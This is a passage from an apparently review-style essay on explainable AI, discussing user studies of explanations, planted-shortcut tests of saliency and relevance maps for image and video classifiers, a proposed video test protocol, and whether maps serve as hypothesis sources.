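Even so, participants valued explanations. They said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

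Each study had only 50 participants, and they weren't bird experts. An ornithologist might see at once that a map marks a part of the bird that two species share. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that people differ widely when they rate vague qualities on a numerical scale. This applies to the ratings, but much less to choosing one class out of four.

### First impressions of a cooking-video tool

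Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, studied explanations of video using a tool that recognised actions, objects and places in cooking videos. Users could search for a combination, such as cutting a carrot. Participants had to decide whether kitchen staff in 30 videos had followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong.

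In the study, some participants started with the rules that exposed the system's strengths, and others with the rules that exposed its weaknesses. About half of each group received explanations, which showed the video segments most relevant to the answer, the activities the system detected in each segment, and its confidence in each part. These explanations are closer to frame relevance than to pixel maps, and they came from a layer built into the system, not from an attribution method.

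Nourani and colleagues analysed answers from 110 participants. Those who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes, which the researchers attribute to relying too much on the system. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Order had a modest effect, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in mistakes.

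Explanations had no significant effect on mistakes or time taken, and they didn't help people predict the system's output. Participants saw 12 pairs, each made up of a frame and a search, and guessed whether the system would report a match. They were right 59.9 per cent of the time with explanations and 60.1 per cent without. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. But those with explanations were more confident in their answers.

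People with explanations also ran fewer searches for each rule. Since their error rate was no higher, the explanations may have saved them work. But in a more dangerous setting, fewer checks combined with unjustified confidence would be worrying. The participants were students who used the tool for about 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether first impressions fade with longer use.

In an experiment with a video activity tool, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) found that inaccurate explanations lowered users' performance and their agreement with the system.

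### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies often give people an easier task than finding a shortcut. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. A network with a shortcut could score well on both questions if its maps looked tidy. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also used human studies to support the interpretability of a system that explains video predictions by the paths things move along.

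*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants maps of photographs that contained at least two kinds of object and asked which kind each map was for, a question with a right answer. This tests whether people can identify the intended class from a map, but they could answer correctly from a map that outlined the right object even if the network had recognised that object from the background.

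A stricter test is to have people predict the network's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 participants studied examples of a model's predictions. One group saw explanations, a second saw none, and a third saw maps of the visually conspicuous parts of each picture, computed without the model. The third group is a useful control because people may look more carefully at any picture with a highlighted area.

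Newer planted-shortcut tests also vary the strength of the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to a proportion of the training pictures ranging from none to all, and trains a separate classifier for each proportion. As the classifiers depend more on the block, a good explanation method should give less weight to real features. This is more informative than a single comparison because a method that always marks conspicuous things would mark the same things at every proportion.

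*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did a similar test with a patch in photographs of dogs. As more training pictures carried the patch, a larger share of the most salient pixels fell inside it, although the researchers examined only five test pictures at each patch frequency. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) varied how common a watermark was and pooled LRP maps over the dataset, aiming to find shortcuts that affect few pictures.

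In all these tests, the researchers know where the mark is. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) covers cases where an auditor suspects that a network uses some attribute, such as a patient's sex, but doesn't know which part of the picture reveals it. The method ranks the regions of the picture by relevance for the suspect network, then compares this ranking with the rankings for two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute.

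### A test for video

No published experiment seems to have planted a shortcut in a video classifier's training clips and checked whether relevance maps revealed it. The closest work on video is by Li and colleagues, who joined clips of kitchen actions to neighbouring footage so that they knew when the action took place. They didn't know whether the network used the action or the footage around it.

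*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs at random moments to speech recordings labelled "happy", so the researchers knew when the shortcut occurred in each recording. The coughs raised the classifier's chance of ranking a happy recording above one with a different label from 76 to 94 per cent.

*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) planted a shortcut in videos used to train models that generate sound. In each clip, a coloured blob moved in one of eight directions over eight frames, and the direction determined the sound. The blob started at a random place, so no single frame showed its direction of movement. The shortcut was the blob's colour, which matched the direction throughout training. When the colours changed, the ordinary model's accuracy on direction fell from 100 to 52 per cent. The experiment did not include relevance maps,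 but the same clips would suit a test of them.

A full test for a video classifier could go as follows:

1. **Plant different kinds of signal.** One could be a small square in two frames of each clip. Another could be a repeated frame, which causes a brief stutter. Neither copy looks unusual on its own, so this would be the counterpart in time of the background blur.
2. **Train comparison networks.** In one group, the signal goes with a single class. In another, it is equally common in all classes, and a third group never sees it. Each group needs several networks.
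3. **Confirm the shortcut.** Add the signal to clips of other classes and count how many predictions switch. Then move it to different frames to find out whether its position matters.
4. **Compare the maps.** Measure the relevance share of the marked frames in the same clips for all three groups.
5. **Test readers.** Ask people who know nothing about the signal what the network relies on, and have them predict its answers for new clips. Some should see normal networks, and some should see uninformative maps.

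The square's position in the clip has to vary. If relevance were spread evenly over 16 frames, a signal in two of them would get 12.5 per cent. But on C3D's average LRP curve, the first frame has more than twice the relevance of the eighth even without a signal, so a test that always put the square in the first frame would overstate how well the method finds it.

The test also depends on how clips are cut. If the square lasts one second of a ten-second video and training draws half-second clips at random, only about one clip in six contains any of it. The network may then fail to learn the shortcut, in which case a map that does not highlight the square would be correct.

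The last step must include normal networks because false alarms can far outnumber real findings. Suppose 5 of 100 networks have a shortcut, and readers flag 4 of those 5 but also 38 of the 95 normal ones. Only about one in ten flagged networks would then have a shortcut.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of relevance maps can reply that a map is a starting point: researchers use it to identify what the network may be using, then run an experiment to test whether it does. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) presents the discovery of "Clever Hans" predictors as a first step towards improving a system. The guidance of Adebayo and colleagues is compatible with this view, since they recommend attribution for confirming a visible signal that the user already suspects.

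This deals well with the false alarms. If a normal network's map marks a hospital tag, removing the tag will show that the prediction doesn't depend on it, and only an experiment is wasted. It also makes the *HIVE* results less damaging for research on strategies, where nobody has to accept or reject a prediction based on one map. But it doesn't help the surgeon or operator who has to judge a single output without time for a follow-up experiment.

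*Back to the Feature* (2025) describes a method that alters a video until the classifier gives it a chosen label. When the target label was "kicking", the altered videos consistently showed someone stepping backwards, with no kick. The researchers then checked the training videos and found that many "kicking" clips showed two people, one of whom moved back to dodge. They hadn't planted this shortcut or known about it. The altered videos were stronger evidence than a heat map would have been, because the classifier labelled them "kicking" even though nobody kicked.

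The reply fails when the map doesn't lead anyone to the right hypothesis. No one will test for background blur after seeing a map that appears to show the model using the background itself, and a stutter in a video could go unnoticed in the same way. SpRAy and other ways of pooling maps make a rare pattern easier to spot, but someone still has to recognise what the pattern means. The traces that Cardozo and colleagues found may eventually help, if software can detect them without training on the same shortcut.

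It also assumes that people will run the experiment. Participants in the cooking-video study became more confident with explanations although their predictions were no better, and someone who already feels sure has little reason to check. Researchers can also skip this step. Few of the claims about game-playing agents that Atrey and colleagues collected came with any evidence beyond the maps.
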